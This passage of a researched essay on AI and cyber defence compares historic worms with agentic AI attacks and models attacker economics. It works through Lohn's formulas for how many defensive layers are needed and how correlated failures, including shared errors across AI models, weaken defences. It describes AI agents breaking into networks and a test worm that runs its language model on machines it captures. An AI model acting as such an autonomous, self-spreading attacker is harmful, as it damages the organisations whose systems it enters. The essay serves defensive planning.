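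The NCSC's May 2025 assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, supports part of this view. The NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" make intrusions more frequent and intense. It also expected a divide between systems that keep pace with AI and a large number that fall behind, because it saw only a remote chance that every defender would have AI tools by 2027. But it attributed most of the added danger to better versions of existing methods, and it considered fully automated advanced attacks unlikely before 2027. The PaperCut and ARTEX campaigns suggest that the NCSC was right about the methods but underestimated automation.

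Marcus Hutchins argues for continuity with earlier attacks, pointing out that attackers have automated their work for decades and that older worms spread much faster than any language model can reason. The table compares four of these worms with the one in the 2026 experiment. The figures for Code Red and Slammer come from *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), those for the Morris worm from Hutchins, and those for WannaCry from Ivezic.

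| Worm | Year | How far and how fast it spread | Method of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris | 1988 | A tenth of the internet in under 24 hours | Fixed in advance |
| Code Red | 2001 | Over 359,000 machines, doubling about every 37 minutes | Fixed in advance |
| Slammer | 2003 | At least 75,000 machines, doubling every 8.5 seconds at first | Fixed in advance |
| WannaCry | 2017 | More than 230,000 machines in a day | Fixed in advance |
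| Guan and colleagues' test worm | 2026 | 20 of 33 machines in seven days | Worked out for each machine |

The Slammer worm was only 376 bytes long. It sent itself to random addresses without waiting for replies, and it reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Network operators began to filter its traffic within an hour, but by then it had infected nearly every machine it could. Moore and colleagues concluded that people could not respond to such worms in time and that defences had to be automatic.

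These examples show that extreme speed and scale are not new, which weakens part of Schneier, Adkins and Evron's argument. However, all four worms repeated methods that their authors had chosen in advance. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw Slammer used six months before the worm appeared, and any machine with that patch was safe from every copy. The patch alone would not protect a machine against an attacker who could look for another way in.

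The variety of flaws that AI can find is therefore the better evidence for a break with the past. Schneier, Adkins and Evron report that the AI company XBOW submitted more than 1,000 new vulnerabilities in a few months to HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws. Seven teams in a US government contest found 54 vulnerabilities in four hours of computing time. Each flaw needs its own repair, so no single patch would stop an attacker who had found them all. But these were authorised searches, and an attacker would still have to turn each flaw into a successful intrusion. Schneier, Adkins and Evron also describe their forecasts as speculation.

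Marcus Hutchins has a stronger argument than speed, which is that the route from a foothold to control of a whole network varies little between companies, so an ordinary script could probably follow it. Criminals haven't bothered to write one because they already succeed often enough by hand, and they can buy most other tools as a service. He adds that average breakout times were already falling before ChatGPT's release in 2022. If most networks have the same few weaknesses, attackers gain little from variety, and defenders who fix those weaknesses will stop large numbers of agents as well as human attackers. The PaperCut agents' domain takeovers fit this account, since each used one of three existing weaknesses.

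But this holds only until a defender fixes the common weaknesses. After that, the danger depends on how many other ways an attacker can find to get in. Marcus Hutchins also wrote in September 2026 that AI-automated attacks were still extremely rare, but the ARTEX campaigns that autumn made that claim hard to maintain.

*Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (Healey, 2026) makes a different case for continuity. In January 2003, the Slammer worm forced the investment bank where Healey worked to cut off internet access for a week. By one estimate, the worms of 1999 to 2004 caused more than $250 billion of losses in 2025 dollars. They needed almost no deception, because nearly every computer had the same flaws. That period ended partly because Microsoft paused 8,500 employees' work on new Windows features for two months while it retrained staff to design secure software.

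Healey expects AI to bring back a similar period, as defenders struggle to patch tens of thousands of newly discovered flaws. Long-running espionage would remain difficult even with AI, because spies have to stay hidden from determined defenders while looking for specific information. Agents' slow progress inside most networks in 2026 is consistent with this, although those agents were not the most capable available.

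Healey's comparison with 2003 is useful for predicting who will suffer, namely the many organisations that run the same flawed software. It is less useful for deciding what to do. The main difference is that a patch for one flaw was enough to stop Slammer, whereas an attacker with thousands of flaws can switch to another when a patch closes the first.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that most real attacks by agents still repeated one method across many targets, and the existing threat model works reasonably well for those. It fails for an attacker who can come up with different attacks faster than defenders can block them. So far, the best demonstration of such an attacker comes from an undefended test network, but the necessary skills are improving quickly. Defenders planning several years ahead should prepare for both kinds of attack.

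### Which targets are worth attacking

Most people have taken few security precautions and still escaped serious harm. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) explains this by how an attacker's costs grow with the number of victims. In a scalable attack, such as spam, reaching twice as many people costs much less than twice as much. A targeted attack takes separate effort for each victim, so its cost doubles when the number of victims doubles.

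Mass attacks can reach far more people than attacks that take human effort for each victim. One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. If an attacker spent an hour on each victim and valued that hour at the US minimum wage, $2,800 would cover 386 victims. Personalising the emails might make them 4.5 times as effective, but at that campaign's returns, this would be profitable only if it added less than 0.003 cents to the cost of each email.

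A targeted attacker has to make up for this small reach by picking people who are worth much more than average. Herley's paper notes that fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, because a small number of very rich people pull up the average. Attackers who must spend effort on each victim therefore ignore most people. An agent that did the same hour's work for ten cents could reach 28,000 people for $2,800. That is still far fewer than the spam campaign reaches, but it includes many people no human attacker would have chosen.

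*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) adds that an attack can work on some people and still lose money overall. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into that person's bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts would yield. An attacker who goes after everyone has to make a profit on average.

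The rule that follows is simple. An attack pays when its probability of success multiplied by the value of the target exceeds its cost. The smallest worthwhile target is therefore the cost divided by the probability of success. At a 10% chance of success, a fall in cost from $10,000 to $100 lowers that minimum from $100,000 to $1,000. More skill lowers it further:

| Cost of one attempt | Smallest worthwhile target at 10% success | Smallest worthwhile target at 50% success |
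|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| $1,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| $100 | $1,000 | $200 |

Value here means what the attacker can expect to collect, which may be far less than the victim loses. A small clinic might lose weeks of work to an attack that earns the criminal $2,000.

Attackers also become less selective when each attempt costs less. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, considers an attacker who cannot see in advance who will be profitable. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed. The attacker then has to find a visible sign, such as a job title or address, that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among everyone else. Such signs are rare, so most profitable targets escape. If the cost of an attack falls to a hundredth, the attacker needs only one success in 2,000. By Herley's formula,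 the sign then has to be only five times as common among profitable targets.

Outnumbering attackers has also protected people. Herley observes that with two billion internet users and a generous estimate of two million attackers, users would still outnumber attackers by 1,000 to one. This ratio is a much weaker sign of safety when one attacker can run thousands of agents.

Faster worms made less popular software a practical target. Moore and colleagues write that before Slammer, experts did not think a program on fewer than about 20,000 machines was particularly vulnerable, because a worm that guessed addresses at random would rarely find a machine running it. Slammer scanned so quickly that a worm like it could infect a group that small in under an hour. AI may now make software with even fewer users a practical target.

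In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to language models. They observe that attackers have had to choose between attacking many targets generically and attacking a few with great care. A program with 10,000 users is cheaper to break into than one with 10 million, but not 1,000 times cheaper, so human attackers have mostly ignored it. A model that can find simple flaws cheaply makes the smaller program worth attacking. The attacker can also tolerate some mistakes, because if 10% of the model's attempts target flaws that don't exist, the attacker loses only about 10% of the proceeds.

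Breaking into a computer does not automatically produce money. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need accomplices to move the money on before that happens. Herley argues that the supply of accomplices, rather than of stolen passwords, limits this kind of theft. If turning each successful break-in into money costs $2,000, a target worth $1,000 is not worth attacking even if the break-in is free.

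AI could reduce some of these costs too. Carlini and colleagues had models search half a million emails from Enron, an American energy company, for material that a criminal could use. The models found over 600 passwords, and more than 95% of what they flagged was correct. A conventional tool found just over 300, and slightly under 70% of what it flagged was correct. The models cost $60 to $100 to run and the tool $1.50, but a thief who valued each password at more than 40 cents would still have gained more by using the models. The models also found evidence of an executive's affair, a kind of blackmail material that conventional tools are poor at spotting.

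The rule does not cover attackers who want something other than money. A government may spend millions to read one official's messages, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face do not seem to have been after money either. A defender needs to consider such attackers separately, even if the organisation's data would sell for very little.

### The limit set by computing power

Even cheap attempts use computing power, and every attacker has a limited supply. Heelan expects that a group's ability to break into networks will soon depend on how many tokens it can process rather than how many hackers it employs. AI lets an attacker make more attempts or put more effort into each one for the same money, but the attacker must still trade one against the other. With $1 million, for example, an attacker could make 10,000 attempts at $100 each or 100 attempts at $10,000 each.

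Ivezic, a security consultant, estimates the cost of searching all business software for flaws at full effort. When Anthropic used Mythos to search the operating system OpenBSD, about a thousand runs cost just under $20,000. Businesses use hundreds of thousands of software products. Searching 100,000 of them at $20,000 each would cost $2 billion, twice the budget RAND gives its most capable attacker for one operation. Prices will fall, but for now attackers get a better return from searching products that many organisations use, such as the software that lets employees log in from home.

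Ivezic goes further and argues that the world doesn't have enough advanced chips for AI to break into millions of systems at once. This is plausible if each system needs a long investigation by one of the strongest models, though Ivezic gives no calculation. The argument doesn't apply to attacks that reuse a finished exploit. The PaperCut agents could enter many organisations quickly on a cheap model because they had done most of the difficult work beforehand. Computing power therefore limits how many different attacks agents can develop much more than how many times they can repeat each one.

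Attackers can also steal computing power. Guan and colleagues designed their worm to run its language model on the machines it captures, and they conclude that each new infection would cost the attacker nothing. Their evidence for this is weaker than for the worm's ability to spread. In the main experiment, the worm's language model ran on shared chips that the researchers provided. In a separate test, the worm set up its model on a captured machine in 22 of 32 attempts. Only five of the 33 machines in the main network represented computers with suitable chips, and many ordinary offices would have none.

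A worm of this kind would spread more slowly where such chips are scarce, because many copies would have to share a few models. Universities, AI companies and cloud providers have far more of these chips, so they may be worth attacking for their computing power even if they hold no data that anyone would pay for.

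## Calculating how many layers of defence are needed

An attacker with enough computing power might still make millions of different attempts on one target. Whether layers of defence could stop them all depends partly on the number of layers, and Lohn's *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* offers the fullest calculation so far of how many are needed. Its main result is that this number grows much more slowly than the number of attacks, which is encouraging for defenders. But one of its worked examples is far too optimistic, and the result weakens quickly if agents get better at defeating each layer.

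### Layers that have to hold

In a blockade, the defender wants every attempt to fail at some layer. The calculation uses four quantities:

- p is the chance that one attempt gets past one layer.
- n is the number of layers.
- N is the number of independent attempts.
- L is the chance that at least one attempt gets past every layer.

Suppose each layer lets through 43% of attempts. The chance of getting past two layers is 0.43 × 0.43, or about 18%, and the chance of getting past n layers is p^n. An attempt therefore fails with probability 1 − p^n, and all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p^n)^N. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

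L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

When L is small, it is roughly N × p^n. With ten layers, a single attempt has about one chance in 4,600 of succeeding, so five attempts have a total chance of about 0.1%. Each further layer multiplies an attempt's chance by 0.43. Three more layers cut it to about a twelfth, so the attacker would need about 12 times as many attempts to keep the same total chance. For each tenfold rise in attempts, the defender needs about 2.7 more layers. To keep L at 0.1%, the defender needs 27 layers against 5 million attempts and 43 layers against 5 trillion.

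Lohn calculated the 43% figure rather than measuring it. He started with ten layers, five attempts and a 0.1% chance of a breach, and worked out what share of attempts each layer could let through. The formula also assumes that all layers are equally strong, which is cautious because uneven layers with the same average let through fewer attempts. For example, two layers that let through 10% and 90% of attempts let through 9% together, while two layers that each let through 50% let through 25% together.

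N counts only independent attempts, so Storm-0940's 151,000 password guesses would add little more than one to N. L covers the period over which the attempts are made. If attackers make the same number of attempts every year, a yearly risk of 0.1% becomes about 1% over a decade. If the number of attempts rises tenfold every year, the defender has to add 2.7 layers a year to keep the risk constant.

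The defender can also keep the number of layers fixed and make each one stronger. The table shows the largest share of attempts that each layer can let through while keeping the total risk at 0.1%.

| Number of layers | Against a million attempts | Against a billion attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 7.5% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 25% | 16% |
| 30 | 50% | 40% |

By this formula, a system with the eight layers that RAND requires at SL5 could withstand a million independent attempts if each layer stopped at least 92.5% of them.

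Whether to buy more layers or stronger ones depends on how much more a stronger layer costs. *Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019) assumes roughly that a layer which fails half as often costs twice as much. On that assumption, the cheapest design uses layers that each let through about 37% of attempts, however many attempts there are. A defender who expects more attacks should then buy more layers of that strength, not stronger ones. Real costs may follow a different pattern, and some strong protections are cheap.

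### Layers that only delay

In a delay strategy, attackers can eventually get through every layer, and the defender tries to catch them first. The defender detects intruders at a rate λ (lambda), which is one divided by the average time to detection. An attacker needs time τ (tau) to get through one layer. The outcome depends on λτ, which is the time needed to get through a layer divided by the average time to detection. If both times are one hour, λτ is 1. If detection takes two hours instead, λτ is 0.5.

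Lohn assumes that the intruder is equally likely to be caught at any moment. The chance of passing one layer unseen is then e^(−λτ), where e is about 2.718. When λτ is 1, this chance is 37%. The chance of passing n layers unseen is e^(−λτn), which takes the place of p^n in the earlier formula:

L = 1 − (1 − e^(−λτn))^N

Numbers again matter less than one might expect. With λτ at 1 and the risk held at 0.1%, the defender needs 21 layers against a million attempts and 35 against a trillion. Relative speed matters much more:

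| Average time to detection | λτ | Layers against a million attempts | Layers against a trillion attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time to get through a layer | 2 | 11 | 18 |
| The same | 1 | 21 | 35 |
| Twice as long | 0.5 | 42 | 70 |
| Ten times as long | 0.1 | 208 | 346 |

If attackers double their speed and the defender does not, the defender needs twice as many layers. Faster detection helps the defender just as much. A defender with 21 layers who halves the time to detection could withstand more than a quadrillion attempts instead of a million.

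If AI speeds up both sides equally, λτ stays the same, but attackers can fit more attempts into each day. Lohn considers 1,000 attackers who keep trying for 100,000 times as long as it takes to get through one layer. The defender needs 25 layers to stop them. If attack and defence both become a million times faster, the number rises only to 39. (The formula for the number of attempts uses the chance of escaping detection where it should use the chance of being detected, but correcting this changes neither figure.)

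In practice, detection is often too slow for a delay strategy to work. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on the security company's investigations of break-ins, reports that the median time between an intruder getting in and someone noticing was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. If the chance of detection is constant over time, the average is about 20 days. If an intruder needed a day to get through each layer, λτ would be 0.05, and the defender would need about 420 layers to withstand a million attempts. If agents got through a layer in an hour, the defender would need about 10,000.

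These numbers are probably too pessimistic for a well-run organisation, because companies that stop an intruder within minutes have little reason to hire Mandiant. In CISA's test, the water utility's staff took just under 11 minutes on average to cut off a computer. Against an intruder who took 11 minutes to get through each layer, λτ would be about 1, and 21 layers would be enough. If agents took one minute per layer, even this unusually quick team would need more than 220 layers.

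Because λ, τ and n are multiplied together in the formula, doubling any one of them has the same effect. Defenders have some control over τ as well as over their own speed. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* suggests making disk encryption slower and holding large file transfers until a person approves them. These delays reduce productivity because ordinary users have to wait too.

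### Attackers who learn

Both calculations so far assume that an attacker starts over with every attempt. A capable agent would remember which layers it had already broken and continue from there. Lohn's third model covers such attackers. In it, A is the number of attackers, d is the chance that the defender detects any one attempt, and u = 1 − d is the chance that the attempt goes unnoticed.

If an attempt has probability p of breaking a layer, the attacker will on average fail (1 − p)/p times before succeeding. At p = 5%, that is 19 failures. To break n layers, the attacker will on average fail n(1 − p)/p times, and each failure is a chance for the defender to notice. The paper therefore puts the chance of getting through unseen at u^(n(1 − p)/p), which gives:

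L = 1 − (1 − u^(n(1 − p)/p))^A

The paper's example has 100,000 attackers and 15 layers, with p and d both at 5%. An attacker has to get away with 285 failures on average, and the chance of that is 0.95^285, or about one in 2.2 million. With all the attackers included, the formula gives a 4.4% chance of a breach.

This figure is much too low. The formula is based on an attacker with average luck, but most attackers who get through are luckier than that. An attacker who breaks a layer on the first try gives the defender almost no chance to notice.

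At each layer, an attacker keeps trying until it either breaks through or is detected. When p and d are equal, each attempt is as likely to break the layer as to give the attacker away, so the attacker has about a one in two chance of passing the layer undetected. The chance of passing 15 such layers is about one in 33,000, so about three out of 100,000 attackers would get through.

Under the paper's assumptions about how the number of failures varies, the exact chance of passing one layer unseen is p/(1 − (1 − p)u), or 51.3%. An attacker then gets through all 15 layers about once in 22,400 campaigns, so the chance that at least one of the 100,000 campaigns succeeds is about 99%. The defender needs 22 layers to bring that chance below 5%.

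The next table shows what happens when one quantity in the example changes.

| Change to the example | Chance of a breach by Lohn's formula | Chance of a breach allowing for luck |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 99% |
| Twice as many attackers | 8.6% | Over 99.9% |
| Twice as many layers | 1 in 50 million | 0.02% |
| Half the chance of breaking a layer | 1 in 110 million | 0.9% |
| Twice the chance of detection | 1 in 110 million | 1.2% |

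The correction doesn't change the paper's main conclusion that modest additions to a defence can offset exponential growth in the number of attackers, although the defender has to start with more layers. Doubling the number of attackers requires about one more layer, and multiplying it by ten requires about three and a half more.

The correction does change which improvement is best. Lohn's rule of thumb for layers that are hard to break and rarely detect anything is that nd/p − ln(A) should exceed 1 by more than a little. In the example, this gives 15 − 11.5 = 3.5, which looks safe. By this rule, doubling n, doubling d and halving p are equally useful. Allowing for luck means replacing nd/p with n × ln(1 + d/p). The example then gives 10.4 − 11.5 = −1.1, so the defence fails. The two versions agree when an attacker is much more likely to break a layer than to be noticed. Once the two chances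 are similar, better detection brings diminishing returns, and adding layers helps more.

### Sharing and repair

The third model assumes that each attacker has to break every layer alone. It also assumes that defenders who catch an attacker can tell from their records which layers it broke, and repair them all. But agents run by a single operator can share what they learn.

Suppose a group of agents shares every success and loses only the agent that was caught each time the defender detects an attempt. At p = 5%, the group needs an average of 20 attempts to break each layer, or about 300 to break all 15. The defender would detect about 15 of those attempts. An operator with a few dozen agents could accept losing 15 of them and would probably get through, even though a lone attacker in the same model succeeds only once in 22,400 campaigns.

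If the defender instead responds to every detection by repairing all the layers the group has broken, all the agents have to start again. The group is then no better off than a single attacker who works very quickly, so thorough repair is as important as detection.

Lohn's 2019 paper shows the same danger with a version of the delay model in which attackers keep breaking layers while defenders keep finding and repairing the breaks. Against one attacker, the number of layers must exceed the time it takes to detect and repair a break divided by the time it takes to find and break a layer. If detection and repair take ten days and finding and breaking a layer takes one, the defender needs more than ten layers. With 100 attackers working on the same layers, the defender needs more than 1,000. The number grows in direct proportion to the number of attackers because once one of them breaks a layer,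 all of them can get through it. The paper compares this to "whack-a-mole" and describes it as untenable for organisations that face many threats.

The model also leaves out two effects that would help the defender. Patching a flaw or resetting a password after catching one attacker stops every other attacker who was relying on it. Attackers who make more attempts are also more likely to be discovered, which can help defenders trace the attacks to their source and disrupt the equipment used to carry them out.

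The calculation also simplifies by treating the number of attackers as fixed in advance. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models how active attackers attract others. Above a critical rate of attraction, the expected number of successful exploits grows without limit. Dividing a fixed defence budget well raises this critical rate. If success attracts attackers in this way, a defender who calculates the number of layers from last year's attacks will have too few.

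All of these formulas also assume that layers fail independently, so they overstate the protection wherever one cause can defeat several layers at once.

### What greater skill does

By these formulas, a large number of attacks is much less worrying than better attacks, because an agent with better methods raises p at every layer it meets, and the effects multiply. The following table shows how many layers keep the total risk at 0.1% for the blockade.

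| Chance of getting past each layer | 10,000 attempts | A million attempts | A billion attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 9 | 12 |
| 31% | 14 | 18 | 24 |
| 43% | 20 | 25 | 33 |
| 74% | 54 | 69 | 92 |
| 90% | 153 | 197 | 263 |

When p is 43%, going from 10,000 attempts to a billion requires 13 more layers. Raising p from 43% to 74% requires 34 more, even with only 10,000 attempts. As p approaches 100%, the number of layers needed grows without limit.

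Two of the rows correspond to published estimates of real defences. The 31% comes from Picus, a company that runs simulated attacks on its customers' systems. Existing security controls prevented 69% of more than 338 million simulated attacks in the first half of 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps*. But this average is a poor guide to p against an agent that can choose its method, because the same controls blocked only 1% of attempts to stop a computer from recording the commands typed into it, according to SecurityBrief US.

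Picus also found that only 14% of the simulated attacks set off an alert. With p at 31% and d at 14% in the model of attackers who learn, and allowing for luck, the defender needs 54 layers to keep the risk from 100,000 attackers below 5%. This estimate is rough because a simulated attack is not the same as an attempt on one layer, and an alert helps only if someone acts on it.

The 74% comes from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which includes a model of a ransomware gang attacking a small business that has a vulnerable web application. After the gang's preparations, the attack has nine steps, from getting in to encrypting the data. The most likely value for the chance of success ranges from 50% to 90% per step, and the gang completes all nine steps in 6.4% of attacks, which is equivalent to nine layers with a p of 74% each. Fifty independent attempts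 would have a 96% chance of at least one success.

The researchers also used language models as simulated experts to estimate how AI would change these chances. Averaging their most likely values over the nine steps gives a p of about 78% with the best AI systems of late 2025, and about 80% with AI that could solve every task in two hacking benchmarks. These small increases would require about 24% and 40% more layers, respectively. On average, the simulated experts' estimates of such probabilities were within 6% of human experts' estimates. Even so, the uncertainty is large. For example, the range for the step of getting in without AI is 25% to 90%.

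Skill matters even more when attackers learn. With 100,000 attackers, a 5% chance of detection and a target risk below 5%, raising p from 5% to 10% increases the number of layers needed from 22 to 39, and raising it to 20% increases the number to 80. Lohn also describes an extreme case in which an attacker always fails on the first attempt at a layer and succeeds on the second. Such an attacker would need only 30 attempts to break 15 layers and would have a 21% chance of doing so undetected.

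A defence with many layers is good at stopping large numbers of mediocre attempts, so attackers have a reason to spend their computing budget on better attempts rather than more of them. The earlier choice was between 10,000 attempts at $100 each and 100 attempts at $10,000 each. If p is 43% for the $100 attempts, the $10,000 attempts are the better choice against ten layers when the extra money raises p above 68%. Against 20 layers, it only has to raise p above 54%.

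### Whether 15 to 30 layers are affordable

Most large organisations own far more than 30 security products. A survey by IBM and Palo Alto Networks found an average of 83, from 29 suppliers, though both companies sell products and services that replace such collections with a single platform, so they benefit if the number looks high. A product counts as a layer only if it stands between the attacker and the target on the route the attacker takes, so an email filter is not a layer against someone who comes in through a print server.

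The shortest route may have very few layers. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let outsiders read other users' private information from web servers. Websites need to let people fetch their own data, and they often keep everyone's data on the same servers, so little else protected it. For a system like that, n may be 1 or 2, even if the organisation has bought many security products.

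An attack with more steps gives the defender more places to add layers. Lockheed Martin's kill chain has seven stages, so two independent barriers at each stage would make 14 layers. Reaching 30 would take an average of more than four per stage, and it is hard to think of even four barriers against the same step that work in different ways.

Each layer also adds false alarms. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) gives the formula for a system that raises an alarm whenever any layer does, and combines it with a limit on how many alerts human analysts can review. If each layer wrongly flags 1% of harmless events, and the layers make their mistakes independently, 15 layers flag 14% of harmless events and 30 layers flag 26%. No human team could check a quarter of everything that happens on a busy network. The defender could make each layer less sensitive, but that would let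 more attacks through.

Extra products can weaken a defence in other ways. In a survey reported by Security Magazine, 77% of respondents said that having too many tools hinders detection, and only 32% were fully confident that their tools were properly configured. These figures reflect opinions, but they are consistent with the 2026 intrusions, in which agents repeatedly got in or gained control through bad settings. A misconfigured layer may have a p close to 100% while still costing money and producing alerts.

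Lohn expects AI to help with some of this, since it could run more defences and investigate more alerts than people. That would make 15 layers realistic for a large company protecting a few valuable things, such as the weights of an AI model, where users can tolerate slow, awkward access. Thirty layers around an ordinary office network would probably make it unusable, and most of the schools in the PaperCut campaign could not afford even eight. For organisations with little money or patience for extra barriers, a few much stronger layers are usually better. Against a billion independent attempts, eight layers that each stop 97% give at least as much protection as 33 that each stop 57%.

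## Checking whether defences fail together

The calculations so far multiply the layers' failure rates, which is correct only if the layers fail for unrelated reasons. In practice, one cause can defeat several layers. An attacker who steals a domain administrator's password can often switch off the antivirus software, change the firewall's rules and delete the backups. Security software usually runs with high privileges on every machine, so a flaw in it can give an attacker control of them all. If a company's email filter, network monitor and alert reviewer all run on one AI model, an attack that works against that model may get past all three.

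### Two examples with invented numbers

Suppose one administrator account controls every layer. An attacker who gets the account can bypass all the layers, so the company is no safer against this attack with 50 of them than with five. If each attempt to trick the account's owner into giving it away has a one-in-a-million chance of success, and attackers make 5 million independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999999^5,000,000, or 99.3%.

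Suppose instead that every layer relies on the same software, which has a 2% chance of containing a flaw that opens them all. If the flaw exists, each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it, so 10,000 attempts will almost certainly find it. The overall risk rises towards 2% but never exceeds it, because no number of attempts will find a flaw that doesn't exist.

| Number of attempts | Risk from tricking the administrator | Risk from the shared flaw |
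|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.002% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 million | 63% | 2.0% |
| 5 million | 99.3% | 2.0% |

More layers barely change the 2% either. With 25 layers that each let through 43% of attempts, the chance that at least one of a million attempts succeeds is 0.07% if the layers fail independently. The shared flaw raises that to 2.07%, and doubling the layers to 50 lowers it only to 2.00%.

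The administrator might fall for any of the attempts, so each one adds to the risk. But the software either has the flaw or doesn't before the first attack begins, and the 2% expresses the defender's uncertainty about which is true. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) argues that probabilities in security often have to express "strength of belief" because they concern one-off events. The defender can lower the 2% by examining the software, or by making some of the layers work without it. New versions can raise it again. If the supplier issues ten updates a year and each has an independent 2% chance of introducing such a flaw, the chance that at least one does is 18%.

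### Layers that sometimes fail together

Many shared causes are weaker than this and only make layers fail together more often than chance would. For two layers that let through shares p₁ and p₂ of attempts, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the standard formula for the share that gets past both:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

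Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two layers' failures. It is 0 if the failures are unrelated, and 1 if the layers fail on exactly the same attempts. The next table applies the formula to two equally strong layers.

| Share that each layer lets through | Past both, if unrelated | Past both, at a correlation of 0.3 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | 18% | 26% | 1.4 times |
| 10% | 1% | 3.7% | 3.7 times |
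| 1% | 0.01% | 0.31% | 31 times |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 301 times |

The same correlation between failures weakens a defence made of strong layers far more than one made of weak layers. An organisation that relies on a few very strong layers because it cannot afford many weak ones therefore has the most to lose from a shared cause of failure.

Correlation between failures is difficult to measure when failures are extremely rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates. If two layers are expected to fail together once in a billion attempts, a defender would need billions of realistic attempts to check.

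### An experiment with 27 programs

Safety engineers met this problem decades ago. One way to make software more reliable is to have several teams write the same program separately, run all the versions and accept the majority's answer. The Airbus A310's flap controls used two such programs, which disconnected the system if they disagreed. The method depends on the teams making different mistakes.

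*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar signals whether to launch an interceptor missile, and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Every program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared their answers with those of a 28th program they trusted.

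Six of the programs never failed, and all but four were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, whereas independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 126. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. The shared mistakes appeared at both universities, and the student with the most experience of this kind of software made several of them.

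About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They also suggest that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. If so, a defender who tests each layer separately could improve every layer without removing the failures the layers share.

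The experiment used one short program and mostly inexperienced programmers. Supporters of the method criticised it, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and supports the original finding. It gave the same specification to 23 models in five agent tools and had them write in three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Changing the language or the tool did not remove the overlap, and many programs made the same geometrical error.

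Voting still reduced failures. Single programs failed 387 times on average, and groups of three that voted failed 131 times. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times. So voting was good at correcting mistakes that only one program made, but it couldn't help when two of the three were wrong together.

### Variety in security

Littlewood and Strigini apply these lessons to attackers, who deliberately look for shared weaknesses. They describe a service that runs on several servers, where the value of extra servers depends on the attack. If an attacker has to guess a different password for each server, the effort grows with the number of servers. If all the servers have the same back door, extra servers add almost no effort. And if damage to one server can corrupt the others, each extra server gives the attacker another way in.

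They also consider a defender who is choosing two intrusion detectors. The two best detectors on the market may make a poor pair if they miss the same attacks. For example, suppose there are two types of attack, and one detector misses 10% of the first type and 50% of the second. If attacks of both types are equally common, it misses 30% overall. The defender can add a detector with the same weakness, or one that also misses 30% overall but has the opposite weakness:

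| Detector added | Missed by both, when the types are equally common | Missed by both, when the attacker uses the type they detect worst |
|---|---|---|
| Same weakness | 13% | 25% |
| Opposite weakness | 5% | 5% |

Multiplying the two averages gives 9%, which is wrong for both pairs. The right-hand column matters more against agents, because they can try both types of attack with little effort and continue with whichever works. Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring detectors separately for each type of attack, since you can't tell from an overall average which detectors complement each other.

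### How often AI models make the same mistakes

AI models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so a defender who uses several of them can still face shared failures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This suggests that a defender who buys the best model from each supplier will get less variety than the number of suppliers implies.

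In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge how one sentence relates to another. Each model was wrong on roughly a third of the items. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Kohli calculates that a majority vote among the nine was worth about 2.2 independent votes, and that adding more models of this kind could not raise this above about 2.6.

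Detectors often work differently from a vote, because a single alarm may be enough to stop an attack. The defence then fails only when every detector misses the attack. If the nine models were detectors with these error rates, attacks would get past all of them 5.1% of the time, about as often as they would get past two or three independent detectors of the same strength. This is only an analogy, since the items were judgement calls on which people also disagree.

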